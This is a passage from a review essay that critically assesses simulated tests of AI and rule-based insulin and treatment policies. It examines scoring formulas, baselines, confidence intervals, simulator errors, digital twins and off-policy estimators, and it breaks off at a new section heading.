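Li and colleagues wrote 32 scenario designs, each combining events that make dosing hard. In one, a person takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises. In another, the pump silently delivers too little insulin while the sensor reads increasingly far above the true value. They adapted each design to between four and eight simulated patients, which gave 212 tasks. Each task lasts 72 hours and fixes the patient, the events and the random seed, so every policy is tested under the same conditions. Because all the designs are difficult, the average over the tasks describes performance on hard days, and the policies could rank differently on ordinary days.

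### How the glucose score works

The scoring program samples the true glucose every five minutes, which the policies never see, and combines three measures:

score = 0.50 × T + 0.35 × L + 0.15 × V

T is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 72 and 144 mg/dL (4 to 8 mmol/L). L is 100 if glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL, and drops steadily to 0 as the time below 70 rises to 15%. V is 100 if the standard deviation of glucose is 18 mg/dL or less, and drops to 0 at 108 mg/dL.

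The formula comes from a published index called COGI, which counts 70 to 180 mg/dL as in range. Li and colleagues narrowed the range, so a reading of 160 after a meal meets the usual clinical target but counts as out of range here. This is one reason OpenAPS, with 51.6% of time in range, looks much worse than similar software does in studies that use the wider range.

Low glucose affects the score much more than high glucose does. One extra percentage point of time below 70 mg/dL lowers the score by 2.33 points through L, as much as losing 4.7 percentage points of time in the band. A patient whose glucose stayed at 250 mg/dL for three days would score 35 + 15 = 50 because it would never be low and would not vary, although glucose that high damages the body over time. Most averages in the main test lie between 61 and 74, so the useful part of the scale is much shorter than 100 points.

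### The main result

Li and colleagues compared five language models with three rule-based policies. The first, basal–bolus, gives a steady background dose (the basal rate) and calculates extra doses (boluses) with the standard formula. The second adds rules for glucose trends, exercise, illness and device problems. The third, OpenAPS, adjusts the background rate and gives small boluses in response to glucose readings.

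| Policy | Decides every | Score | Time in band (T) | Low glucose (L) | Variability (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal–bolus | 15 min | 61.16 | 33.82 | 94.54 | 74.42 |
| Basal–bolus with event rules | 15 min | 63.57 | 38.35 | 95.04 | 74.21 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.19 | 51.62 | 96.45 | 77.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.54 | 54.58 | 97.29 | 81.28 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.58 | 49.07 | 97.93 | 78.42 |
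| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.61 | 44.95 | 97.25 | 80.64 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.15 | 43.58 | 96.65 | 76.90 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.25 | 41.00 | 96.80 | 79.17 |

More time in the band accounts for 1.48 points of Claude Opus 5.5's lead over OpenAPS, steadier glucose for 0.57 and fewer lows for 0.29. The extra time is 2.96 percentage points, or about 43 minutes a day. *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose* (Tejedor, Hjerde and colleagues, 2023) describes a rise of five percentage points, about an hour a day, as significant, although it uses the wider range.

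### Testing the comparison

OpenAPS made a decision every 15 minutes, while the language models made one every 60 minutes, plus up to six extra a day triggered by events such as alarms. This put the language models at a disadvantage. When Li and colleagues slowed OpenAPS to one decision an hour, its score fell to 63.20, so at equal intervals Claude Opus 5.5 would lead by about 10 points.

OpenAPS needs very little computing, so there is no reason to run it slowly. The simulated sensor gives a new reading every five minutes, but in the main test OpenAPS ran every 15 minutes and acted on only every third reading. Shortening its interval from 30 to 15 minutes had raised its score by 2.79 points, which is more than the language model's lead. Running it every five minutes might have closed the gap.

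In three extra cases, Li and colleagues ran a controller built on OpenAPS every five minutes, with a different pump and a faster insulin. The controller scored 71.77, 79.12 and 67.67, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone on the same pump scored 80.56, 80.22 and 74.67. Using the two together scored 85.19, 82.75 and 74.51, which is higher than Claude alone in the first two cases and almost the same in the third. These results favour the language model, but three cases with one run each are too few to be conclusive.

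All the policies received the same readings but took different actions. Li and colleagues describe OpenAPS as setting only background rates and small boluses. The language model also ordered finger-prick checks, replaced a leaking infusion set and gave patients fast-acting sugar when their glucose was low. In two of the published cases, patients on OpenAPS spent 6.13% and 11.00% of the time below 70 mg/dL. A real user who felt shaky would probably have eaten something, so the test may overstate how much time people using OpenAPS spend with low glucose.

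No policy received meal reports, which matters most for the two basal–bolus rules because they give a meal bolus only when someone reports a meal. In the main test, they could correct high glucose only after it had risen. The rules for exercise and illness also depend on reports that were not provided. The language model's leads of 12.4 and 10.0 points over these baselines are therefore weak evidence about people who count their carbohydrates and dose for them. OpenAPS is a fairer comparison because it can detect an unannounced meal from rising glucose, although Li and colleagues used an approximate version of that feature.

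The language models' instructions also included the scoring rule and a preference for glucose between 5 and 6 mmol/L (90 to 108 mg/dL) when that was safe. Li and colleagues do not describe adjusting OpenAPS to this narrow range. Emerson and colleagues found that changing a PID controller's glucose target could nearly halve its risk score, so a lead of 2.35 points could easily depend on OpenAPS's target. Running OpenAPS with several targets and reporting the best result would show whether it does.

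The language models' averages include only completed episodes, and Li and colleagues don't say how many were incomplete or why. A few randomly lost connections would not bias the averages, but failures might be more common on hard tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 were missing 10 of the 212 episodes and would have scored about 47 on each, as it did in one published case, its average would fall from 73.54 to 72.3 and its lead would halve. Reporting the average over the tasks that both policies completed would remove this doubt.

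Li and colleagues mention no repeated runs in the main test. This is probably a minor weakness for the average, to judge from a separate seven-day experiment on six tasks. It compared four ways of using the agent's notes on each patient:

| Use of notes | Score on day 1 | Score over the week |
|---|---|---|
| Erase them every night | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Keep them | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Keep them and plan from an evening review | 72.7 | 78.7 |
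| Also check how earlier plans worked | 74.3 | 79.0 |

On the first day, the agent had no earlier notes under any of the four conditions, so the differences of up to 1.7 points between them are probably chance. Each average covers six tasks, so this suggests that repeated runs of one task differ by a couple of points over a day. This noise would nearly disappear in an average over 212 tasks, although it could be larger over three days or on harder tasks. The experiment also provides moderate evidence that reviewing notes helps. The gain of 7.6 points is well above the first-day noise, but it comes from one run per condition on each of six tasks.

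The best model was picked from five, which is another reason for caution. Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS. The other four models scored between 0.6 and 4.9 points lower than OpenAPS, and the average of all five was 69.2, about two points below it. The result therefore supports a claim about Claude Opus 5.5, not about language models in general. If the five models were equally good and their errors were independent, with a standard error of one point each, the best would look about 1.2 points better than it was from selection alone. Real differences between the models probably explain most of the 7.3-point spread, so this bias is likely to be smaller.

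### The uncertainty of the 2.35-point lead

Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals, although the gap between the two policies varies greatly from task to task. They describe three cases in detail.

| Case | Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAPS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl of 9, sensor reads too high | 72.75 | 48.52 | +24.22 |
| Woman of 39, skipped meals and long exercise | 85.06 | 77.73 | +7.33 |
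| Adolescent girl, leaking infusion site | 47.37 | 66.20 | −18.83 |

The nine-year-old skipped breakfast after taking insulin for it, then exercised while the sensor failed to show her glucose falling. On the first morning, the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL, but the agent checked it with a finger-prick test, which read 50, and gave her sugar. On the third morning, the agent cited the two earlier lows and cut her background dose before the next low.

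With the adolescent girl, the agent found the leak and replaced the infusion set after 13 hours. When the leak came back on the second and third days, the agent didn't replace the set again. It kept ordering insulin, 60 boluses in all, and blamed unreported food or changing insulin needs. Her glucose was in the band only 10.65% of the time. The case still scored 47, including 35 points because her glucose was never low.

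Nobody outside the project can calculate the standard error of the lead without the gaps for all 212 tasks, but an assumed standard deviation shows what is at stake. The three published gaps have a standard deviation of about 22. Li and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the typical spread is probably smaller. With a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the average gap would be

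15 / √212 ≈ 1.0 if the 212 tasks are independent

15 / √32 ≈ 2.7 if only the 32 designs are

With the smaller standard error, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead over OpenAPS runs from 0.3 to 4.4, so Claude Opus 5.5 would be ahead. With the larger one, it runs from −2.8 to 7.5, so OpenAPS could be the better policy.

The larger value assumes that every person in a design produces the same gap. The truth probably lies in between. If ρ is the share of the variation in the gap that comes from differences between designs, and each design has about 6.6 tasks, the standard error is roughly

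(15 / √212) × √(1 + 5.6ρ)

With ρ = 0.3 this gives 1.7, and the interval runs from −1.0 to 5.7. The interval stays above zero only if ρ is below about 0.06. A value that low would be surprising, because the published gaps seem to come largely from the designs. Any patient whose sensor fails to show low glucose will benefit from finger-prick checks, and any patient with a recurring leak will suffer if the agent doesn't look for it again. The eight patient types also recur across designs, which could further reduce the independent evidence.

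Li and colleagues could settle this without new simulations. They have both policies' scores on the same tasks, so they could use a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole designs and report a confidence interval for the average gap between the scores.

### The value of more information

In the main test, the language model had to infer meals, exercise and faults from glucose readings. Li and colleagues also tested how much better it did when it was given this information directly. They used two scenarios, a leaking infusion site and a day of mixed exercise, each with a 39-year-old man. At the lowest level of information, Claude Opus 5.5 had only device readings and its own records. The middle level added the time and carbohydrate content of each meal. The highest level added written reports, such as meal plans and descriptions of coming events. Each score in the table comes from one 72-hour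 run.

| Scenario | Information | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking infusion site | Device readings | 62.10 | 59.94 | 55.19 | 51.59 |
| Leaking infusion site | Plus meals | 66.70 | 69.57 | 60.07 | 56.00 |
| Leaking infusion site | Plus written reports | 97.80 | 98.96 | 98.38 | 99.71 |
| Mixed exercise | Device readings | 85.27 | 85.41 | 82.12 | 81.59 |
| Mixed exercise | Plus meals | 98.78 | 96.18 | 96.29 | 92.55 |
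| Mixed exercise | Plus written reports | 98.84 | 98.67 | 97.86 | 94.39 |

Full information raised the score much more than frequent decisions did in both scenarios. With hourly decisions, full information added 43.2 points in the leak scenario and 15.7 in the exercise scenario. When the model had device readings alone, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added 10.5 and 3.7 points. Deciding every 15 minutes also used about 4.2 times as much input text as deciding every hour.

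Different information helped in the two scenarios. For exercise, knowing about meals gave 14.2 of the 15.7 points. For the leak, it gave only 4.9 of the 43.2, and the written reports gave the rest. People with a leaking infusion site often don't know about it. If the reports mentioned the leak, the score of 98 shows what the model can do after someone has found it, and finding it is the hard part of the task.

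Li and colleagues didn't test the rule-based policies with meal reports. Testing them this way would show whether the language model uses a report better than the standard formula does. It could also change the ranking, because the basal–bolus rules could then dose for meals.

### An adaptive adviser and its untuned rival

A baseline's starting settings can matter as much as the information it receives. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues, 2025) tests an adviser called ABBA for people who inject insulin and measure their glucose by finger prick. ABBA uses the standard bolus formula but learns the formula's settings. After each meal, it adjusts the carbohydrate ratio and a factor for the patient's current state, with separate values for breakfast, lunch and dinner. Once a day, it adjusts the background dose.

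The comparison was with a standard adviser that applies the same kind of formula with fixed settings. Panagiotou and colleagues ran both advisers for 90 days on 101 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2, who ate three meals and a snack each day. They also simulated errors in carbohydrate counting and halved the type 1 patients' insulin sensitivity between 4 and 8 a.m. When glucose fell below 30 mg/dL, a level at which people can lose consciousness, the simulated patient took 20 g of glucose as a "rescue meal". The totals in the last row of the table are calculated from the reported averages per affected patient.

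| Measure | Type 1, standard | Type 1, ABBA | Type 2, standard | Type 2, ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 70.6% | 80.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% |
| Time below 70 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Time above 180 | 25.0% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 18.9% |
| Patients with at least one rescue meal | 12 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Rescue meals in total | 160 | 34 | 1,472 | 56 |

In type 1 diabetes, the average gain in time in range was 9.5 percentage points, or 2.3 hours a day, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across patients. Counting each patient as a separate test gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gain is more than ten times that, which makes it much stronger statistical evidence than DiabAgent's 2.35-point lead.

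The results for rescue meals, which treat severe lows, are less clearly good. In type 1 diabetes, ABBA cut the number of rescue meals by almost 80%, but 19 patients needed at least one under ABBA, compared with 12 under the standard adviser. Most of those 19 patients needed one or two in 90 days.

The comparison in type 2 diabetes is much weaker because the standard adviser started with worse settings. The simulator supplied suitable values for each type 1 patient, but Panagiotou and colleagues calculated the type 2 values from standard equations and describe them as sub-optimal. One type 2 patient needed 528 rescue meals under the standard adviser, nearly six a day for three months and more than a third of the type 2 total. A clinician would have changed that dose. About 7 of the 11.8 percentage points that ABBA gained in type 2 came from less time below range, so much of its advantage probably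 came from correcting bad starting values.

Also, the standard adviser in the type 1 comparison kept its settings for 90 days, whereas a doctor would change them if a patient often had low blood glucose. ABBA's lead was only 2.4 points in the first four weeks but grew to 13.0 in the last four. In the first week on ABBA, time in range was 69.7%, slightly below the 71.7% of the previous two weeks on the standard adviser. A better test would compare ABBA with an adviser whose settings a simulated clinician corrects every few weeks. Panagiotou and colleagues also chose some of ABBA's learning settings using glucose data from the same simulated adults, so a test on new patients would be cleaner.

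### A language model trained to copy a learned policy

In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) trained two small open language models to copy the doses of a reinforcement-learning policy and explain each dose in words, whereas DiabAgent left its models' weights unchanged. A separate program with fixed limits checks every dose before the pump delivers it. Sarkar describes a test on ten adults and ten adolescents in the UVA/Padova simulator, over 24-hour episodes with 180 g of carbohydrate not announced to the controller. Sarkar compared the models with the reinforcement-learning policy and with a basal–bolus rule that was given meal information in advance but included human errors in carbohydrate counting. An episode counted as a failure if glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

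| Patients | Policy | Time in range | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Basal–bolus rule | 69.78% | 0.35% |
| Adults | Reinforcement learning | 69.12% | 2.79% |
| Adults | Qwen3 8B | 71.30% | 1.70% |
| Adults | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 73.50% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents | Basal–bolus rule | 70.23% | 0.00% |
| Adolescents | Reinforcement learning | 63.72% | 4.93% |
| Adolescents | Qwen3 8B | 64.10% | 1.60% |
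| Adolescents | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 64.33% | 1.48% |

The headline figure of 73.5% is for adults. In adolescents, the basal–bolus rule kept patients in range for about six percentage points more of the time than either language model did. The rule also caused fewer failures in both groups. A failure rate of 1.6% per day means about six life-threatening events a year for each patient, compared with about one under the rule.

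Many of these numbers come from an older study. A note under Sarkar's table describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a reinforcement-learning controller of that name. The basal–bolus and reinforcement-learning rows match the 2024 results to the last digit. LLaMA's row for adolescents is identical to the 2024 row for G2P2C in time in range, failures, two risk indices and every standard deviation. Two different policies tested with random events would not agree so closely by chance, so the row can't count as a measurement of the language model. LLaMA's adult result has no such match, but it deserves little weight until Sarkar publishes the simulation records.

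The choice of baseline also exaggerates the benefit of copying. Sarkar describes the original policy as including G2P2C's two extra training phases, which teach it to predict glucose and to plan ahead, but the table uses the 2024 result for a version without them. The full G2P2C kept adults' glucose in range 72.69% of the time with 1.62% failures, almost the same as LLaMA's 73.50% and 1.60%. The table is therefore not good evidence for Sarkar's suggestion that turning the policy into a language model made it safer.

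### Earlier tests against simple rules

In the 2024 study, simple rules matched or beat a learned policy. Hettiarachchi and colleagues tested the policy, G2P2C, against two basal–bolus rules that gave each meal dose 20 minutes before the meal. One rule had exact carbohydrate counts and the other had counts with realistic errors. In adolescents, the rules kept patients in range 71.43% and 70.23% of the time, against 64.33% for G2P2C, and neither rule had a failure in 15,000 simulated days. G2P2C had no notice of meals, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that information from the skill of the controller. Still, an adolescent willing to announce meals would do better with the rules in this simulator.

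In adults, G2P2C outperformed the rule with exact counts by 1.67 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant because each policy was run for 15,000 simulated days, but its effect size of 0.09 was below the study's threshold for a small effect. G2P2C also had about four times as many failures.

The details of a coded rule can matter more than the choice between a rule and a learned policy. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (2022) compares two basal-bolus rules, one that corrects high glucose at every meal and one that skips the correction if the patient has eaten in the past three hours. Without this pause, the rule can correct the same high reading twice. On average, simulated children under that rule completed only 78% of a ten-day test before their glucose left the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, outside which the test assumes serious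 damage or death. With the pause, every child completed the test but spent more time at high glucose. The study's learned policy kept patients in the target range longer than either rule, but its safety advantage would have looked much larger if the rule without the pause had been the only baseline.

A baseline tuned to the patient can be hard to beat. Tejedor and colleagues tested several versions of deep Q-learning on one simulated 70 kg patient. The baseline was a constant background rate of 6.43 milliunits of insulin per minute, which they had calculated to be optimal for that patient, and the standard formula supplied the meal doses. Every 30 minutes, the learned policies could stop the pump, use the optimal rate or triple it. Only some of them beat the baseline, although any of them could have matched it by always choosing the optimal rate.

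## Whether a win in simulation carries over to patients

ABBA's lead over the standard adviser was more than ten times its standard error, but every patient in that comparison was simulated with the same set of equations. If the equations are wrong about how people respond to insulin, the lead may not hold in real patients. This problem affects learned policies more than protocols, because training steers them towards whatever raises the simulated score, including actions that score well only because of the simulator's mistakes.

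### Profiting from a simulator's errors

A policy's simulated value differs from its value in real patients by some error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

An AI policy's measured lead over a protocol is its real lead plus e(AI) − e(protocol), where e is the simulator's error in estimating a policy's value. Training favours policies with a high simulated value, J_sim, and a positive error raises J_sim just as real benefit does, so e(AI) tends to be positive. Clinicians usually write protocols without reference to the simulator, so e(protocol) could be positive or negative. The measured lead will therefore tend to be too large.

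Suppose the protocol prescribes a drug that saves 80% of patients with some condition, both in the hospital and in the simulator. A rarer drug saves 60%, but only five patients in the records received it, and all five happened to live. A simulator fitted to these records gives the rarer drug a survival rate of 100%, and a policy trained there will learn to prescribe it. The policy beats the protocol by 20 percentage points in the simulator but would do 20 points worse in the hospital.

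Small errors can have the same effect. Suppose sixteen treatments are equally good, but the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the treatment that looks best will look about 8.8 points better than it is. A protocol that named one treatment in advance would gain nothing on average from these errors.

Testing on new simulated patients doesn't reveal this problem. It corrects for luck in choosing the best of several policies, because new patients bring new chance events. But they respond to treatment through the same function f, so the rare drug saves all of them too, and a larger test only measures the false advantage more precisely.

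### A policy scored in its own digital twin

Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, trained policies on the records of 587 people with ovarian cancer, which covered 2,552 treatments in 47 combinations. A treatment earned a reward of 1 if the patient became tumour-free and 0 otherwise. The digital twin is a set of five neural networks that predict a patient's next state, and another network predicts the reward. The researchers used these networks in training the policies. To test a policy, they ran it inside the twin and added up the predicted rewards, multiplying each by 0.99 for every step of delay.

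Qin and colleagues' policy averaged 33.26. The next best method, Double DQN, averaged 14.06, and three others scored between 1.58 and 7.03. Qin and colleagues describe their lead over Double DQN as a 136% higher predicted benefit, but there are good reasons not to interpret it as a benefit to patients.

If predicted rewards stay between 0 and 1, as in the records, a return of 33.26 takes at least 41 steps, even if every step earns the highest possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, 41 such steps add up to 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33.8. The records contain about 4.3 treatments per patient, so most of the return would come from simulated treatment far beyond what the data can check.

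The twin's reported accuracy doesn't establish that a win would carry over to patients either. Its predictions explained 82% of the variation in patients' next states across 500 test histories, and the reward network explained 87% across 7,395 observations. Both figures probably come from the invented patients on whom the researchers also tested their system, since the test set had only 59 ovarian patients and the whole dataset has only 2,552 treatments.

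The policy rules out treatments that doctors rarely chose for similar patients, which limits how far it can exploit the twin. In five sample cases, it recommended the type of treatment the patient had received. This agreement is weak evidence of quality, since the limit on rare treatments pushes the policy towards what doctors already do.

The main comparison also has no clinician policy. Running the doctors' recorded treatment habits through the twin would at least show whether 33.26 is better than usual care by the twin's own measure. Every method passed all the safety checks, but for ovarian cancer these covered factors such as cancer stage, age and fitness, not drug side effects. Qin and colleagues limit their claim to decision support for one group of patients within a learned twin.

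### Changing the patients

A simple check is to train a policy on some simulated patients and test it on others whose bodies work differently. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this with eight learning methods designed to keep harm below a set limit. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine combinations, they trained a policy on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others.

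The table shows time in range and a risk index that penalises low glucose more than high glucose. Lower risk is better.

| Method | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patients | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
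| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues give more than 80% time in range and a risk below 5 as examples of what training should achieve. Every method except PCPO met both targets on the training patients, but none met either on new patients. The spread among the seven successful methods also shrank, from 6.6 points on the training patients to 3.6 on the new ones, so choosing a method by its training score would have gained little.

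This is a severe test because each policy was trained on only one patient. A policy trained on a hundred patients would probably lose less. The researchers also trained the policies on one-day episodes and tested them on seven-day ones, so the longer period may account for part of the loss if the training-patient scores came from single days. But the test can't reveal errors in the equations themselves, because all the patients follow the same family of equations with different parameters.

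The table doesn't include a clinical protocol. A bolus formula with settings fitted to each patient might lose much less performance on new patients than a policy that learned one patient's doses, so the ranking of AI and protocol could reverse. A study should test both on new patients before claiming that its comparison holds for them.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that forecasts glucose two hours ahead for each candidate action and steers the policy away from actions likely to push glucose too low or too high. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield raised time in range by 13.5 points for CPO and 14.2 for PPO-Lag. In type 1, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 8.1. But they trained the forecasting model on glucose traces from the same simulator, so these results have the same weakness as the digital twin's. A model that learned the simulator's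 equations will forecast glucose more accurately in simulated patients than in real ones.

### Changing the simulator

Testing a finished policy in a second simulator, built differently, can show whether its lead depends on the first simulator. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide an example from psychiatry in *MIND*, though their task is diagnosis instead of treatment. Their system, also called MIND, questions a simulated patient for up to ten turns and then chooses one of four categories: depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, or another condition. A language model plays the patient from a profile the researchers drew from real records.

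The default simulated patient and MIND both use Qwen3, so MIND might have done well by exploiting a familiar style of answer. The researchers repeated the test with two patient models from other families.

| Model playing the patient | Qwen3-8B (fine-tuned) | DDO | MIND | MIND's lead over DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 9.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.1% | 58.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 |
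| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.8% | 57.2% | 66.1% | 8.9 |

All three systems did slightly worse with unfamiliar simulated patients, but their order and the gaps between them hardly changed. This is good evidence that MIND's lead doesn't depend on how Qwen3 phrases its answers. It is weaker evidence about real patients, because the profiles and the rules for answering stayed the same. If the profiles omit something that real patients would say, all three simulators omit it.

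MIND's lead over DDO was smaller in a test without simulated patients. Li and colleagues had both systems diagnose cases from 1,200 public dialogues that another group had constructed from patient records. MIND was right in 53.8% of cases and DDO in 48.6%, a gap of 5.2 points. The systems couldn't ask questions in this test, so the gap may be smaller because MIND couldn't use its questioning skills, rather than because the simulator had inflated its lead.

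Researchers can test an insulin policy on a simulator with different equations, as well as on different virtual patients. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* tests a dosing rule derived from one glucose model on 99 virtual patients simulated with another, over two days with several meals and a period of exercise. The second model's parameters didn't translate easily into the settings the rule needs, so the researchers first had to estimate those settings from simulated glucose data. Anyone who moves a policy between simulators may face this problem. A policy can do badly in the second simulator because of poor settings rather than a poor strategy, and for a fair comparison the protocol's settings must be chosen just as carefully.

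### Varying uncertain parameters

Often only one simulator exists, and its builders are unsure of some of its parameter values. They can vary those values within plausible limits and check whether the AI policy still beats the protocol. The policy should stay fixed during this test, because the aim is to learn how it performs if the simulator it was trained on was wrong. Retraining it for each new set of values would instead show how well the training method adapts to a known simulator.

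Changing a simulator's numbers one at a time can miss a reversal that appears only when two change together. In Lee and Liu's antibiotic ward, resistant bacteria grow at 0.55 per day and the body removes 0.10, leaving a net growth of 0.45. Only the strongest drug, which removes 0.50 per day, shrinks the infection. If the drug were 5% weaker, it would remove 0.475, and if the bacteria grew 5% faster, their net growth would be 0.4775. The drug would still shrink the infection after either change alone, but with both, the infection would grow under every drug. The learned policy relied heavily on the strongest drug, so two small errors might remove much of the policy's advantage.

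A more thorough approach is to draw several hundred complete sets of parameters, run both policies on the same patients under each set, and report how often the AI policy's lead exceeds the margin of clinical importance and where it disappears. Zhao argues that a credible result should identify the range of environments in which a policy remains acceptable, not just one in which it wins. The parameter ranges need to reflect changes that could really happen, such as a different mix of patients, fewer staff or a new standard of care, because a worst case calculated from the wrong ranges can make a policy look more reliable than it is.

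Benchmarks with invented diseases need the same care. Hargrave and colleagues suggest setting EpiCare's ranges according to how many treatments exist for the disease of interest, how often each one works, how easily the disease's hidden states can be told apart, and how many visits a patient usually makes.

### What the FDA accepted, and what trials found

The UVA/Padova simulator has the longest record of treatments moving from simulated to real patients. In 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials, which come before trials in people, for certain insulin treatments. These included closed-loop algorithms, which automatically adjust an insulin pump based on glucose readings. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* also lists modified insulins and glucose sensors among the products covered. Developers could use results from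 simulated patients to justify starting a human trial, but they still had to run the trial.

Closed-loop algorithms have since been tested in both simulation and patient trials. Hypoglycaemia, an important measure of safety, was much more common in the trial patients than in the virtual ones, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). In response, the developers revised the model and submitted the new version to the FDA in 2013, as Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) describe in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. They changed how the model handles low glucose. They also adjusted the virtual patients' carbohydrate ratios and correction factors to make glucose after meals more realistic, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*.

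A simulator that understates low glucose could change which policy looks better. Suppose that in the simulator, an AI controller keeps patients' glucose in range for 8 percentage points more of the time than a protocol does, but leaves it below 70 mg/dL 3% of the time, compared with 2% under the protocol. The extra point of low glucose may seem acceptable given the added time in range. If real patients spend three times as long below 70, the rates become 9% and 6%, and the difference grows to three points. The simulator made both policies look safer than they were, but it understated low glucose by more for the more aggressive AI controller.

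The revised simulator then matched the glucose traces of a clinical trial. This is valuable evidence, but it concerns a population under the treatments used in that trial. A new policy may put patients in situations that rarely occurred there. Comparing the policy with a protocol also requires the simulator to predict the difference between the two treatments correctly. Testing this directly would mean running both in the simulator and in a trial, then checking whether the difference between them is the same.

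A simulator that matches a population also may not reproduce individuals. Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016), in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects*, point out that the simulator had represented a trial population well, but nobody had yet estimated its parameters from the data of people with type 1 diabetes. When they did so, eight years after the FDA's decision, they found that each person's insulin sensitivity varied with no specific pattern. The simulator was useful throughout that time, but results from any version should be trusted only as far as that version had been validated. Sun and colleagues likewise ask for rigorous prospective validation before anyone claims that a digital twin for diabetes is ready for the clinic.

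### Checking estimates from records against known answers

Off-policy evaluation uses hospital records instead of simulated patients, but it has to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. Hargrave and colleagues tested its accuracy on simulated records, where they could also measure how the policy performed. They applied five common estimators to 131,072 held-out episodes from EpiCare's simulated trial, then compared each estimate with the policy's actual average over 1,000 new simulated patients.

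Plain importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the number of patients. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, which limits the effect of a few very large weights. The per-decision versions weight each reward only by the treatments up to that point. The direct method trains a model to predict returns and uses its predictions as the estimate.

The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square error) in points of return, across eight diseases and four training runs per disease. AWAC and EDAC are the two learning methods missing from the earlier results table.

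| Estimator | Behaviour cloning | AWAC | EDAC | TD3+BC | IQL | DQN | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 81.0 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted | 2.3 | 4.3 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision | 2.3 | 4.4 | 35.6 | 112.8 | 38.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 6.7 | 8.4 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Direct method | 12.3 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |
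| Did the policy beat the coded clinician? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The off-policy estimators were accurate only for behaviour cloning and AWAC, the two policies that most often chose the same treatments as the trial. Neither policy beat the coded clinician. For the four policies that did, the estimates were off by 10.7 to 112.8 points.

Weighted importance sampling was more accurate than the other estimators on the two strongest policies. CQL's real lead over the clinician was about 39 points, so the estimator's error of 10.7 would usually leave the lead visible. TD3+BC's lead was only 13 points, and the same estimator missed its value by 36. Someone choosing an estimator for real records could not tell which of these situations applied.

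The errors come mostly from a shortage of matching patients. If the trial gave all sixteen treatments equally often, about 32 of its 131,072 patients, or one in 4,096, would receive any particular sequence of three treatments. Only two would receive a particular sequence of four. In the largest real trial of this kind, with 2,876 patients, fewer than one on average would match a sequence of three. Hargrave and colleagues expect real records to be even harder, although they note that other settings of the benchmark might give better estimates. They report the size of the errors but not their direction, so an estimator could be inflating every policy equally and still rank the policies correctly.

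Agreement between a simulator and an estimate from records is reassuring only if the two are independent. If researchers fitted the simulator to the same records, both will reproduce the same hidden differences between patients. Zhao similarly points out that estimators can agree because they share an assumption.

### A sepsis policy in records and in doctors' hands

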